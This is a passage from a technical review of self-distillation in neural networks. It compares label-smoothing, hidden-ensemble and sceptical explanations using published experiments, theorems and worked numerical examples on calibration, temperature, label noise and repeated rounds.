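Zhang and Sabuncu's matched comparison does not show each method at its best, because they lacked the computing power to tune the hyperparameters. They also left out post-hoc temperature scaling and did not measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Measuring discrimination would have been useful because it is where this view differs most clearly from ordinary label smoothing. If the teacher smooths hard examples more, the student's discrimination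 should be better.

### Temperature on the teacher or on both networks

The calibration results depend on whether the training loss divides the student's logits by the temperature as well as the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues divide both, while Zhang and Sabuncu divide only the teacher's.

The logits of 4, 2 and 1 from the first section show why this matters. Suppose these are the teacher's logits for some image, the training temperature is 2 and alpha is 1:

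- If only the teacher's logits are divided by 2, the student matches its target when its own logits are 2, 1 and 0.5. In use it gives the softer prediction of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.
- If both networks' logits are divided by 2, the student matches its target when its logits are 4, 2 and 1. After training the temperature goes back to 1, and the student gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, exactly as the teacher did.

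In the second case the student has copied its teacher's overconfidence. Adding a label loss makes the overconfidence worse, because it still pushes the correct logit up.

Zhang and Sabuncu tested both versions with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The student's ECE was almost identical to the teacher's when they applied the temperature to both networks, and generally much lower when they applied it to the teacher only. In one setting, however, temperatures above 3 produced a fairly large ECE, probably because the teacher's softened predictions were too unconfident. A temperature of 4 in that setting gave excellent accuracy but poor calibration. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest choosing alpha and the temperature by NLL, which reflects both accuracy and calibration.

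This finding limits the earlier argument in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* that distillation should improve calibration as label smoothing does. The loss in that paper applies the temperature to both networks, and Zhang and Sabuncu found no calibration benefit with that form of the loss.

It also suggests a simpler explanation for some of the gain. With alpha at 1 and the temperature on the teacher only, a student that perfectly matches its targets reproduces the teacher's predictions after post-hoc temperature scaling, with the correction built into the student's weights. Such a student could have a much lower ECE than its teacher even if the differences between examples contributed nothing.

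### How little a teacher needs to know

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) make a related but different claim in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*. They describe distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution instead of a uniform one, and argue that softening the labels matters at least as much as the teacher's information about which classes are similar. If so, even a poor teacher should help the student.

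They first used weak networks to teach stronger ones. MobileNetV2, a small network with an accuracy of 68.4% on CIFAR-100, raised the accuracy of the larger ResNet-18 from 75.9% to 77.3%. They then used a ResNet-18 trained for only one epoch, with an accuracy of 15.5%, to teach MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 improved by 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 points with a fully trained ResNet-18 as the teacher. The one-epoch teacher had still learned something, since guessing among 100 classes gives an accuracy of 1%, and its predictions may have contained some information about which classes look alike.

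Yuan and colleagues also built a "virtual teacher" that contains no such information. It gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. They then soften these probabilities with a temperature of at least 20. On CIFAR-100, a temperature of 20 gives the true class about 0.016 and every other class about 0.010, which is close to uniform. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100. In the self-distillation column, the teacher is a trained copy of the same network.

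| Network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Self-distillation | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.9% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 77.2% |

The virtual teacher did about as well as real teachers, though its target depends only on the label. For accuracy, then, smoothing does not always have to be fitted to each example. On ImageNet, the virtual teacher raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.65 points, compared with 0.64 for self-distillation and about half a point for label smoothing.

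The virtual teacher differs from plain label smoothing because the temperature also applies to the student. In *Extending Label Smoothing Regularization with Self-Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derive the effect for a fully uniform teacher. If the temperature T is high and the student's logits average zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit z is approximately z / (K × T²). The loss therefore pulls every logit towards zero in proportion to its size, so it mainly discourages large logits.

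Zhang and Sabuncu also found signs that self-distillation limits overfitting in general. Its relative benefit shrank on CIFAR-10 as they added training data, and on CIFAR-100 as they increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. These results fit both Zhang and Sabuncu's account and that of Yuan and colleagues.

### Self-distillation does not always soften predictions

Label smoothing always makes the training target less certain than the label. Sultan (2023) points out in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* that self-distillation may or may not make the final model less certain than ordinary training does, depending on the teacher. A teacher's entropy can be anywhere between zero and the maximum, so a confident teacher can make a student more confident.

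Sultan tested this on four text classification tasks with DistilBERT, a small language model, at a temperature of 1. The table shows the average entropy of the predictions on test data.

| Task | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.112 | 0.690 | 0.074 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.142 | 0.675 | 0.134 |
| Is a film review positive? | 0.110 | 0.445 | 0.098 |
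| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.270 | 0.810 | 0.276 |

Self-distillation lowered entropy on three tasks and raised it very slightly on the fourth, while accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The teacher's confidence explains whether entropy rose or fell. BERT, a larger model, was more confident than DistilBERT after ordinary training, and the students it taught were more confident than the self-distilled ones on all four tasks. When DistilBERT taught BERT, BERT's entropy rose on three of the four tasks.

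The contrast with label smoothing looks larger than it would at ordinary smoothing strengths. Sultan chose each method's settings by their validation results, which gave a smoothing share of 0.9 on the paraphrase task. With two classes, the targets are then 0.55 and 0.45. The self-distilled models also trained for 1.5 to 4 times as many epochs as the ordinary ones, which may have added to their confidence, though Sultan reports that their entropy was lower throughout training. Each result comes from a single run. Sultan did not measure calibration, and lower entropy does not necessarily mean worse calibration.

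Sultan uses this evidence to challenge Yuan and colleagues' claim and treats example-specific smoothing as a separate idea, because there the teacher adds information about the task. The results still matter for Zhang and Sabuncu's account, because they show that self-distillation does not automatically reduce confidence. In Zhang and Sabuncu's matched comparison, the chosen temperature determined how soft the targets were.

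### One target per example, or one per class

Other experiments test which part of the teacher's prediction a student needs. Furlanello and colleagues proposed two. In the first, the student trains on ordinary labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's confidence. In the second, the student trains on the teacher's predictions after all but the highest probability are shuffled among the remaining classes, which destroys the information about which classes are similar.

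Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ten-layer teacher. An eight-layer student reached 86.9% accuracy with ordinary training and 88.5% with distillation. Weighting by the teacher's confidence gave 87.0%, but assigning the same weights to the wrong images gave 87.4%, so the weights did not help by identifying particular images. Shuffling the wrong-class probabilities gave 87.7%, so the student kept about half of the gain from distillation. A six-layer student kept about four fifths. Class similarity therefore seems to contribute to accuracy, but much of the gain remains without it. The experiment is only indirect evidence about self-distillation, because these students had a larger teacher and weighting an image's loss is not the same as smoothing its label.

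Soft targets shared by a whole class can also carry information about similar classes. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) recorded how often the network confused each class with every other, and used a running average of these rates as the target for every image of a class. They compared this method with PS-KD, whose targets differ between images, in 300 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. The shared targets gave higher accuracy on ResNet-34 (78.5% against 77.3%) and ResNet-50 (79.4% against 78.4%), and slightly lower accuracy on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

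If shared targets work this well, fitting them to each image may add little accuracy. But Kang and Kim's own method alternates between soft targets and ordinary labels, on a schedule they tuned on CIFAR-100. Their PS-KD results also look weak. They found no gain for ResNet-50, whereas Adelöw and colleagues found a gain of about two points. Kang and Kim did not measure calibration or discrimination, where differences between images should matter most.

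PS-KD may lose much of the variation between images. Adelöw and colleagues split each prediction into the average prediction for its class and the image's deviation from that average. On CIFAR-10, the deviations shrank towards zero, to varying degrees, in all the earlier self-distillation methods they tested. They attribute this to the repeated use of one-hot labels. As the deviations shrink, the soft targets approach a single target per class and lose the variation that is supposed to distinguish self-distillation from label smoothing.

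Label smoothing can remove the same information from a teacher. In one experiment by Müller and colleagues, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a test error of 0.59%, slightly better than one trained with dropout, but its student did much worse, at 0.91%. Later researchers disputed the general conclusion that smoothed teachers are worse. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) links the disagreement to temperature and finds that distillation from smoothed teachers becomes ineffective at higher temperatures.

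An experiment on a language model compares uniform and context-specific smoothing more directly. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to call software tools. Its teacher was a slowly updated copy of the model that was given the correct response. Accuracy was 60.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 66.3% with self-distillation. Uniform label smoothing, tested at five strengths, added at most about three points and sometimes lowered accuracy.

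Zhu and colleagues also examined how the teacher distributed probability among the incorrect tokens. In 41 places where the correct token was "Next" and the teacher's prediction was uncertain, the most probable alternative was one of seven tokens, depending on the context. Label smoothing cannot reproduce this because it gives every alternative the same probability. The result supports using targets that depend on the context, but it covers only one model and one task, and it concerns accuracy rather than calibration.

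## The view that self-distillation is a hidden ensemble

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that a teacher helps its student by passing on features, which are patterns in the input that indicate a class. In the label-smoothing view, the teacher helps by softening the labels.

Their argument starts from a puzzle about ensembles. They trained the same large network on CIFAR-100 ten times with different random seeds. Every run fitted the training images almost perfectly, and test accuracy averaged 81.5% and hardly varied between runs (standard deviation 0.16 points). Yet averaging the ten networks' outputs raised accuracy to 84.7%, so the networks must make different mistakes even though they share a design, a training set and a training method.

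### Several features, any of which is enough

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by what they call the data's multi-view structure. A photograph of a car can show wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is enough to recognise the car. Most photographs show all of them, but one taken from the front may hide the wheels.

A network trained on one-hot labels quickly learns some of these features, and its random starting weights determine which. It then classifies most training images correctly, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The network memorises the remaining images because there are too few of them for it to learn the missing features. It reaches perfect training accuracy but fails on new images that lack the features it learned. Networks with different starting weights learn different features, so averaging their outputs makes use of more features than any one network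 learned.

Soft targets can pass these features to a single network. Suppose the teacher recognises cats by their eyes and the student recognises them by their ears. In one photograph of a car, the headlights look slightly like cat eyes, so the teacher gives "cat" a small probability, while the student gives it almost none. The student can match the teacher only by learning to detect the eyes. A one-hot label would not teach it this, because the student already classifies the photograph correctly.

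In self-distillation, the student learns both its teacher's features and those its own random initialization leads it to. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as forming an ensemble of two networks and distilling it into one of them, all in a single step.

### A count with two features per class

This example adapts a thought experiment from the paper. A test set has 500 cars, recognisable by wheels or headlights, and 500 cats, recognisable by eyes or ears. In each class, 400 images show both features, 50 show only the first and 50 show only the second. A network fails on any image that shows none of the features it has learned.

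The teacher has learned wheels and eyes. It gets the 800 images with both features right, plus 50 cars that show only wheels and 50 cats that show only eyes, which makes 900. A student trained on labels alone would also get 900 right, though not necessarily the same 900. Its random start leads to one of four equally likely outcomes:

| Features the student would learn alone | Features after self-distillation | Correct before | Correct after |
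|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels, eyes | Wheels, eyes | 900 | 900 |
| Headlights, eyes | Wheels, headlights, eyes | 900 | 950 |
| Wheels, ears | Wheels, eyes, ears | 900 | 950 |
| Headlights, ears | All four | 900 | 1,000 |

After self-distillation, the student gets 950 of the 1,000 images right on average, so the expected error rate falls from 10% to 5%. With hundreds of classes, chance differences average out, and almost every student comes close to halving the error rate. An ensemble of many networks would almost certainly cover all four features and get all 1,000 images right.

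### What the theorems assume and prove

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a simplified setting. There are many classes, each with two features, and all the features are orthogonal vectors. Each image consists of patches, a few containing features and the rest containing noise. A small fraction μ of the images show one of their class's features clearly and the other only faintly. The rest show both, and all labels are correct.

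The network has two layers and is convolutional, meaning it applies the same weights to every patch. Its activation function suppresses weak signals. Training uses gradient descent on the whole training set, with small random starting weights and a very small learning rate. For self-distillation, the proof also assumes that the two features of a class are about equally strong in the images that show both.

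Under these conditions, the following results hold with high probability:

- A single network has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.
- An average of several networks has an error of at most 0.001μ, and so does a single network distilled from it.
- A self-distilled network has an error of at most 0.26μ.

In the example above, μ is 0.2, so the errors of 10% and 5% correspond to 0.5μ and 0.25μ.

The self-distillation in the theorem differs from the usual kind in two ways. First, the student is a second network that has already trained on the labels from its own random start, and it then trains on the teacher's predictions alone. In experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li got almost the same accuracy this way as with a student that started from scratch. Second, the training rule raises the student's score for a class when the student's softened probability is below the teacher's, but does nothing when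 it is above. The rule can therefore add features but never directly lowers a score, so it leaves out much of the effect that the smoothing view relies on.

The theorems concern only which class gets the highest score, so they prove nothing about calibration. Learning more features could still reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy. If the student in the example kept an average confidence of 0.99 while its accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.95, its overconfidence gap would shrink from 0.09 to 0.04. But the theory does not show that confidence would stay the same.

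### The paper's own experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary networks with fixed-feature models, in which the random initialization determines the features and training only chooses how to weight them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100. In the fourth column, they trained the average of several networks as if it were one large network.

| Model | Single | Ensemble of ten | Average trained as one | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
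|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Fixed random features | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% | 27.6% |

Ensembling helps both fixed-feature models and ordinary networks, but apparently for different reasons. Averaging fixed-feature models gives a larger pool of features, and training them together uses that pool even better. Distillation fails for these models because a single one cannot acquire the others' features. Ordinary networks gain little or nothing from being trained together, but distillation can give a single network much of the ensemble's advantage. The contrast is less clear for self-distillation on CIFAR-10, where three of the nine fixed-feature models improved by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

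Self-distillation also worked better than the simplest form of the theory predicts. With two features per class, self-distillation should give half the gain of distilling a full ensemble. Across the paper's six ordinary networks on CIFAR-100, it gave between 66% and 93% of that gain. Each network may learn more than half of the available features, or the soft targets may also help in some other way.

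Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether images offer several sufficient features. They split the channels of an intermediate layer's output into eight groups and trained a separate network on each group. In one case, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of an ensemble of eight fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Each group therefore carried enough information for most images, and the ensemble recovered most of what any one network missed. Ensembles rarely helped on artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, which lack this structure.

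Later work supports the assumption about the data. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) includes heatmaps in which separate parts of a car contribute to its recognition. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) combined the internal features of networks that differed only in their random seeds. The combined features did substantially better than a single network of equal size in several tests on new kinds of data, so the networks had learned different things. But they carried little extra information about the original task on familiar data, which is where self-distillation's accuracy gains usually appear.

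### New features or softer outputs

If self-distillation is a hidden ensemble, the student must gain features that it would not have learned alone. The smoothing view doesn't require this, because the student could keep the same features and only become less extreme in its outputs.

A model can improve without new features. The virtual teacher of Yuan and colleagues has no learned features, yet it raised accuracy about as much as self-distillation did. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) studies a model in which only the last layer learns, so its features cannot change. Self-distillation still helped when some training labels were wrong, because it in effect averages the labels of similar images. The analysis replaces the softmax with a linear approximation, but experiments also confirmed the benefit.

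Kang and Kim looked for the features directly. They trained 20 ordinary ResNet-18 networks and 20 students of a larger ResNet-152, then grouped internal activations that behaved alike across networks. The students shared 170 of these features with their teachers, while the ordinary networks shared only 96. This fits the idea that soft targets pass on features. But the students used fewer features per image, about 60 against 71, which would be surprising if they had added their teacher's features to their own. Kang and Kim attribute the gain to closer agreement with the teacher, not to entirely new features. The experiment used a larger teacher, so it did not test self-distillation.

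A third explanation is also that the student concentrates on fewer patterns. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) build on the fact that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first. For linear regression, they show that a teacher trained for time T has learned a share 1 − e^(−λT) of a pattern of strength λ. The student's share is the teacher's share multiplied by the share the student would have learned from the original labels. If the teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 39% of a weak one, a student trained for the same time learns about 90% and 15%. The student therefore relies relatively more on the strong pattern than the teacher does. They found a similar effect in small neural networks.

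This account also leads to a prediction about confidence. In more than 20 settings, Nagarajan and colleagues found that students usually exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels, even in self-distillation. On images where the teacher was unsure, the student was often even less sure. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident where the teacher was confident. Uniformly softer outputs would not produce this increase in confidence.

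Repeating self-distillation also tests this view. If every generation has a new random start and keeps its teacher's features, the error in the two-feature example should halve each round, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 in 12 settings. The first round raised accuracy in 11 of them, but only two settings improved in every round. In all six settings without strong data augmentation, accuracy fell in the second round. In a typical case, it went from 95.57% to 95.84%, then to 95.60% and 95.59%.

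Allen-Zhu and Li had also found that further rounds add very little. The first student may already have had most of the available features, but that would explain a plateau better than a return to the teacher's level. However, the differences are small, and the standard deviation between runs is as high as 0.17 points.

Pham and colleagues suggest instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their measurements of several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 support this, but their results on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, do not. The first student on SVHN was more accurate than its teacher (95.9% against 95.2%), yet its minimum was slightly sharper on both of their measures.

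### Whether the student needs its own random start

Under the theorem's training rule, a student that begins as an exact copy of its teacher does not change, so it needs a different initialization to learn features of its own. In the smoothing view, the effect of self-distillation comes from the soft targets, and a second random initialization has no special role.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Self-Distillation*, tested a setting close to the theorem's. They trained eight VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100 from different seeds, then ran one round of self-distillation for every combination of teacher and student. Students that started from a different trained network did better than students that started from the teacher's own weights. The hidden-ensemble view predicts this result, but the result does not show that features are the cause. Another possible explanation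 is that a student that starts as a copy of its teacher stays close to its old solution because the teacher's part of the loss begins at zero.

An experiment with untrained teachers provides evidence against the ensemble view. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained students to match a network with random weights, without labels. They then froze each student and trained a linear classifier on its features. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 46.0% accuracy with a ResNet-18 student's features, against 35.5% with the teacher's and 39.0% with the raw pixels. The student had learned useful features that the teacher could not have passed on. Students that started very close to the teacher did better than those that started independently, but both improved. These accuracies are far below those of normally trained networks, so other effects may dominate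 when the teacher has learned something.

Some of the most widely used methods, including PS-KD and CS-KD, use only one random initialization. Their teachers come from the student's own training run, so they have no independently learned features to contribute. Both methods still often improved accuracy, and the hidden-ensemble view cannot explain those gains. It applies more naturally to born-again networks, where each student begins with new random weights.

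## The view that a model cannot learn reliability from itself

The sceptical view is that self-distillation can only reshape what the network has already learned, because it usually adds no new data. The training data and chance together determine the soft targets, so the targets contain no new facts about the world. If a teacher is confident that a photograph of a wolf shows a dog, nothing in its output marks this as a mistake.

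Reshaping can still be useful. Weight decay adds no information either, yet it often improves predictions because it stops a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A sceptic can accept that self-distillation helps, but holds that the benefit is a kind of regularisation that eventually runs out, and that the model's own predictions do not show when this happens. Much of the evidence comes from models simple enough to solve exactly.

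### How repeated rounds erase weak patterns

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, study a model that fits noisy points with the smoothest curve whose mean squared error on the training targets stays within a fixed tolerance. A student then fits the predictions of this first model, the teacher, at the same points in the same way. Its training doesn't use the labels, so alpha is 1.

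The targets are a sum of components, which range from broad, smooth patterns to rapid wiggles. Each component has a strength d, which is high for patterns that the model can fit without much loss of smoothness. Fitting multiplies each component by:

d / (d + penalty)

This factor is always below 1 and is smallest for the weakest components. The student learns from targets that have already shrunk once, and its own fit shrinks them again.

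A simplified version keeps the penalty at 0.1 in every round. Each round multiplies a component of strength 1.0 by 0.91 and one of strength 0.1 by 0.5. After five rounds, the first fitted to the labels and the other four to predictions, 0.62 of the strong component remains but only 0.03 of the weak one.

Whether this helps depends on what the components contain. Suppose the strong one is a real pattern of size 1 and the weak one is noise of size 0.4. The first fit shrinks the pattern to 0.91 and the noise to 0.20, for a squared error of 0.09² + 0.20², or 0.048. The second fit lowers the error to 0.040 because it removes more noise than signal. The third raises it to 0.064, and by the fifth it is 0.144, almost as high as the 0.16 of the raw labels.

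A larger penalty in a single fit does not have the same effect. One fit can favour the strong component over the weak one by a factor of at most 10, the ratio of their strengths, however large the penalty. Five fits at a penalty of 0.1 favour it by a factor of 20. In this example, the best single fit has an error of about 0.043, slightly higher than the 0.040 after one round of self-distillation.

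In the full theory, the tolerance stays fixed and the penalty changes from round to round. Once the targets shrink enough that their mean square is within the tolerance, a curve that is zero everywhere is acceptable, and the model collapses to it. This happened after four fits in an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. If the tolerance were zero, each student would reproduce its teacher.

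Mobahi and colleagues also ran many rounds of self-distillation with ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over the rounds, accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Their theory applies to squared error and, at best, to very wide networks, but they saw a similar pattern with cross-entropy. The pattern also fits the second-round declines that Pham and colleagues found.

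The predictions fade towards zero, so this failure differs from growing overconfidence. The model also relies more and more on its strongest pattern, whether or not that pattern is right. If the strong component in the example were misleading and the weak one useful, further rounds would erase the weak one first.

New inputs do not prevent the decline if their targets still come from the teacher. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse linear regression with more features than examples, where every student gets fresh inputs. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, the noise variance is 1, and a signal of size 1 lies in a direction with 25 times the variance of the others. Their formulas give an error of 1.07 for the first model and 0.69, 0.62 and 0.71 for the next three. By the tenth student, the error is above 3.

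The U-shape appears only if the signal lies in a direction of unusually high variance. If all directions have the same variance, the error only rises or only falls. With no penalty and at least as many examples as features, each student copies its teacher exactly.

### What the true labels put back

Mixing in the true labels prevents the collapse. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, prove this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits curves with a fixed penalty, as in the simplified example. If alpha is the same in every round and below 1, the share of a component that remains approaches:

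d / (d + penalty / (1 − alpha))

With half the weight on the labels, the effective penalty is 0.2, so the two components settle near 0.83 and 0.33. The table continues the example.

| Number of fits | Strong and weak components, teacher only | Squared error | Strong and weak components, half labels | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 and 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.91 and 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.83 and 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.87 and 0.38 | 0.040 |
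| 3 | 0.75 and 0.13 | 0.064 | 0.85 and 0.34 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.62 and 0.03 | 0.144 | 0.84 and 0.33 | 0.045 |
| No limit | 0 and 0 | 1.000 | 0.83 and 0.33 | 0.046 |

The labels make extra rounds much less harmful, but the formula also gives some support to the sceptic, because the end point is exactly what ordinary training would produce with a penalty of 0.2. In the long run, anything self-distillation with a fixed mixture achieves could also be achieved by changing the penalty, and its distinctive effect appears only in the early rounds.

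### Why an imperfect copy can do better

These theories assume that the student finds the best fit to its targets, but real networks often don't. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, which includes how often the student and teacher predict the same class. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100 using only the predictions of a teacher with the same architecture. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights, but the two networks agreed on only 77% of test images.

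Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the training images only from 79% to 83%. To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started students at different points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way towards the teacher converged to a different, worse solution. Those that started three eighths of the way or closer agreed with the teacher almost perfectly. The student therefore has enough capacity to match the teacher, but training has difficulty finding the weights that do so.

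Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference to agreement or accuracy. This fits poorly with the hidden-ensemble view, in which a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher should have fewer features of its own to add.

A student that matched its teacher on every image would have the same accuracy, so it can be more accurate than its teacher only if they disagree on some images. Suppose they disagree on 23 images in 100, and the student is right on seven of these and the teacher on six. The student is then one percentage point more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues gave a ResNet-56 student extra synthetic images labelled by its teacher, the student matched the teacher more closely, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. On handwritten digits, a small network reached over 99% agreement with its teacher and gained no accuracy.

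These results support the sceptic in one respect, because the student's advantage comes from the predictions on which it differs from the teacher. Random copying errors would not be enough to produce that advantage, since the student has to be right more often than the teacher where they disagree. Regularisation could bias the student's departures towards correct answers. When the teacher was an ensemble, and so better than a single network, the student's accuracy rose slightly with its fidelity to the teacher.

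Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity in self-distillation always stayed below 100%, but higher fidelity went with larger gains on small datasets. That comparison covers several dataset sizes, so the amount of data may have affected both fidelity and the gains. For distillation between language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance. When fidelity is low, the student may also be poorly calibrated even if its teacher is well calibrated.

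### When self-distillation corrects wrong labels

Wrong training labels offer a direct test of whether a model can correct mistakes it has learned. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula for a simplified classifier in which each student sees only its teacher's predictions. Counting the teacher as the first fit, the prediction for a training image after t fits is:

p^t × own label + (q^t − p^t) × average label of its true class + (1 − q^t) × uniform prediction

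Here p and q are between 0 and 1, and p is smaller, so an image's own label fades faster than the average label of similar images.

Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, 30% of the labels in each class are wrong, p is 0.4 and q is 0.9. For a cat labelled "dog", the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and the student gives it 0.55, so the student corrects the label. For a correctly labelled cat, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.71. If 60% of the labels were wrong, the class average would give the wrong class the higher probability, and no number of rounds could correct it.

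Averaging also cannot correct an error that similar images share. If annotators labelled every husky as a wolf, averaging a husky's label with those of its nearest neighbours would still give "wolf".

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, prove a related result for logistic regression with the cross-entropy loss. They assume two equally common classes, randomly flipped labels and unlimited data. Images from different classes have nothing in common, and any two from the same class are equally similar. The student uses the teacher's penalty and sees only its soft targets. There are three cases:

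- With few wrong labels, the teacher already recovers every true label.
- With more, the teacher repeats every wrong label but the student corrects them all.
- With still more, both repeat every wrong label.

For one choice of penalty, the theorem guarantees that self-distillation helps when between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are wrong. The actual range is wider, but self-distillation helps in this model only when there is enough noise to cause the teacher to make errors and not so much that the student can't correct them.

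Das and Sanghavi also trained a classification layer on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-34. The table shows the student's gain in test accuracy over its teacher, in percentage points, with alpha set to 1. In the "similar classes" column, every wrong label came from a related class, such as another kind of fish.

| Share of wrong labels | Caltech-256, random errors | CIFAR-100, random errors | CIFAR-100, similar classes | Food-101, random errors |
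|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 2.80 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 4.19 | 1.12 |

With clean labels there was no gain. Born-again networks do improve on clean labels, but they retrain the whole network, whereas these students could change only the last layer.

Under heavy noise, the best alpha can exceed 1, which gives the label a negative weight. Suppose a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", and the teacher gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. At an alpha of 1, the target is still higher for "dog". At 1.5, the target for "dog" is 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.4, and the target for "cat" is 0.6. With half the Caltech-256 labels wrong, raising alpha from 1 to 1.5 increased the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points.

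The correction may worsen discrimination. Das and Sanghavi show, in theory and in experiments, that the student's predictions vary less within a class than the teacher's do. This is useful if the variation comes from wrong labels, but if the variation reflects how hard each image is, the student loses information that its confidence should contain.

*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) drops the assumption that the classes are cleanly separable and studies a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points, with settings tuned for the lowest test error. Most of the gain from self-distillation came from correcting labels, and rounding the teacher's predictions to 0 or 1 often worked nearly as well as leaving them as probabilities. Without label noise, the improvement was under 0.4 percentage points.

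Self-distillation helped most on medium-sized datasets. With little data, the teacher is too inaccurate to correct labels, and with a lot of data, it has few errors left. Takanami and colleagues saw part of this pattern on real photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped. A classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18 gained about five points with medium-sized datasets and almost nothing with large ones.

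In their analysis, endless rounds of self-distillation can also reduce the classifier to random guessing. This happens when the classes are equally common, the penalty is very large and there are too few examples for the amount of noise in the inputs. When the classes are unequal, the penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant term that favours the more common class, so the classifier eventually assigns almost everything to that class. Holding the constant at its value in the first model largely solved this problem.

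### Choosing how far to trust the teacher

The most favourable theory for self-distillation lets alpha take any value. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, study linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where the student uses the same data and penalty as its teacher. Let R be the teacher's expected squared error on new data and R′ the rate at which it changes as the penalty rises. Let D be the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained with alpha at 1. Then:

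best alpha = −(penalty / 2) × R′ / D

reduction in error = (penalty² / 4) × R′² / D

The best student has strictly lower error than its teacher whenever D and R′ are both nonzero. If the penalty is too small, R′ is negative and the best alpha is positive. The best alpha is negative when the penalty is too large, because moving the target away from the teacher's prediction undoes some of the excess shrinkage. At the teacher's best penalty, R′ is zero and self-distillation changes nothing. In the earlier two-component example, the best alpha of about 0.74 lowers the error from 0.048 to 0.039.

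That also beats the best single fit, at 0.043, but this does not always happen with real data. Dang and colleagues compared the best student at any penalty with the best ordinary model on four datasets. The student did better on blog posts and air quality, and tied on crime statistics and CIFAR-10 image features.

Choosing a new alpha in each round also removes the eventual decline. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, point out that a longer series of rounds can always reproduce the result of a shorter one, so an extra round never hurts if the alphas are chosen optimally. Many rounds can reduce the excess error by a factor proportional to the number of independent directions in the data, but only if the directions have different strengths and the signal lies along the strongest one. On real regression tasks, they reduced squared error by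 up to 47%.

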